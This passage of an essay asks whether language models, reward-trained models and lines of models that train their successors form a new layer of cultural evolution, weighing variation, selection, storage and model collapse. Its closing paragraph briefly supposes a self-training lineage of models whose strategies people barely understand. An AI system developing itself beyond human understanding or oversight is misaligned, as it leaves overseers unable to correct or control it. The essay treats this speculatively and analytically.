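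The new layer would also have its own variation, because rewarding a lucky combination of steps in one attempt can lead a model to use it regularly. Abdulsalam and colleagues' models learned shortcuts that were absent from their pretraining data. Models already influence other models through synthetic reasoning traces, and Go players have learned from a machine's discoveries and built on them.

The comparison with breeding also shows the main weakness of this case. Breeders didn't write the wolf's genome, but people wrote most of the text that a language model starts from, and rewards usually strengthen steps that come from that text. The evidence that reinforcement learning creates new strategies comes mostly from small models and artificial puzzles. AlphaGo Zero is a much clearer example of a separate process, but it isn't a language model.

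### From one model to a line of models

The answer also depends on the system, because a base model, a model trained with rewards, and a group of models that train their successors meet the four conditions to different degrees.

| | Base model | Model trained with rewards | Models that train successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Differences among the people who wrote the text | The model's own attempts, built mostly from inherited steps | Attempts by many models |
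| Selection | Writers, readers and the developers who filter the text | Automatic checks, on problems that people choose | Automatic checks, and people's choices about what to train on |
| Store | Weights | Weights | Weights and text written by models |
| Influence on other learning | Users, learning from prompts and later training | Users and learning from prompts | Later models and their users |

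A base model belongs to the cultural layer. It can write things that nobody has written, but pretraining gives it no way to identify and keep the good ones. The variation and selection took place earlier, among people. The weights are a new kind of store, and they also hold general abilities, such as pattern-finding, that don't depend on human text. But a new store isn't enough to make a new layer, since writing was also a new store and didn't make one.

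In reward training, a model tries things out and keeps what succeeds, which a library can't do. This is separate from culture in the way a person's own practice is. A violinist learns a bowing technique from her teacher and then improves it over thousands of hours, and those hours are individual learning even though the technique came from someone else. So a single model trained with rewards is better described as a new kind of individual learner than as a rival to culture. What it discovers will be lost when people stop using its weights, unless someone else learns it first.

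Culture goes beyond individual learning because each generation can start from what the last one found. A line of models can do the same if each model produces the worked solutions that train the next. The word "wait" has spread through many models in this way, though probably no developer intended it. This shows transmission between models, but it isn't good evidence of selection, since later models may have copied the word only because it was in their training data.

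A line of models that learned only from one another could also run short of variation. Brinkmann and colleagues describe model collapse, in which repeated training on machine-written material narrows a model's output until only a few kinds remain. Chance alone can remove a rare strategy. If 1 percent of a model's solutions use it, and a developer trains the next model on 100 solutions drawn at random, the probability that none of them shows the strategy is

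0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The next model might then have no example of the strategy to learn from. Larger samples make such losses less likely, and new attempts during reinforcement learning could recover a lost strategy. Human culture may preserve diversity through biases that pull in different directions. Brinkmann and colleagues think people may be needed to prevent diversity from collapsing, but that machines could probably find similar ways to maintain it without them.

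On present evidence, lines of models have their own store of solutions and a growing influence on people and on one another. They also generate some of their own variation. Selection is the condition they meet least well, because developers still decide which solutions to keep, which models to retire and what the next model should be good at. Developers make these decisions for human purposes, so for now each line as a whole remains part of human culture, even though reward training within it is a separate learning process.

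That could change without any model having desires or beliefs. Suppose one model set the problems, checked the solutions and trained the next, and later models kept whichever strategies made their own successors learn better. People might supply the electricity but understand very little about those strategies. Starting from human text wouldn't by itself make this process part of human culture, just as starting from brains that genes built doesn't make culture a form of genetic evolution.
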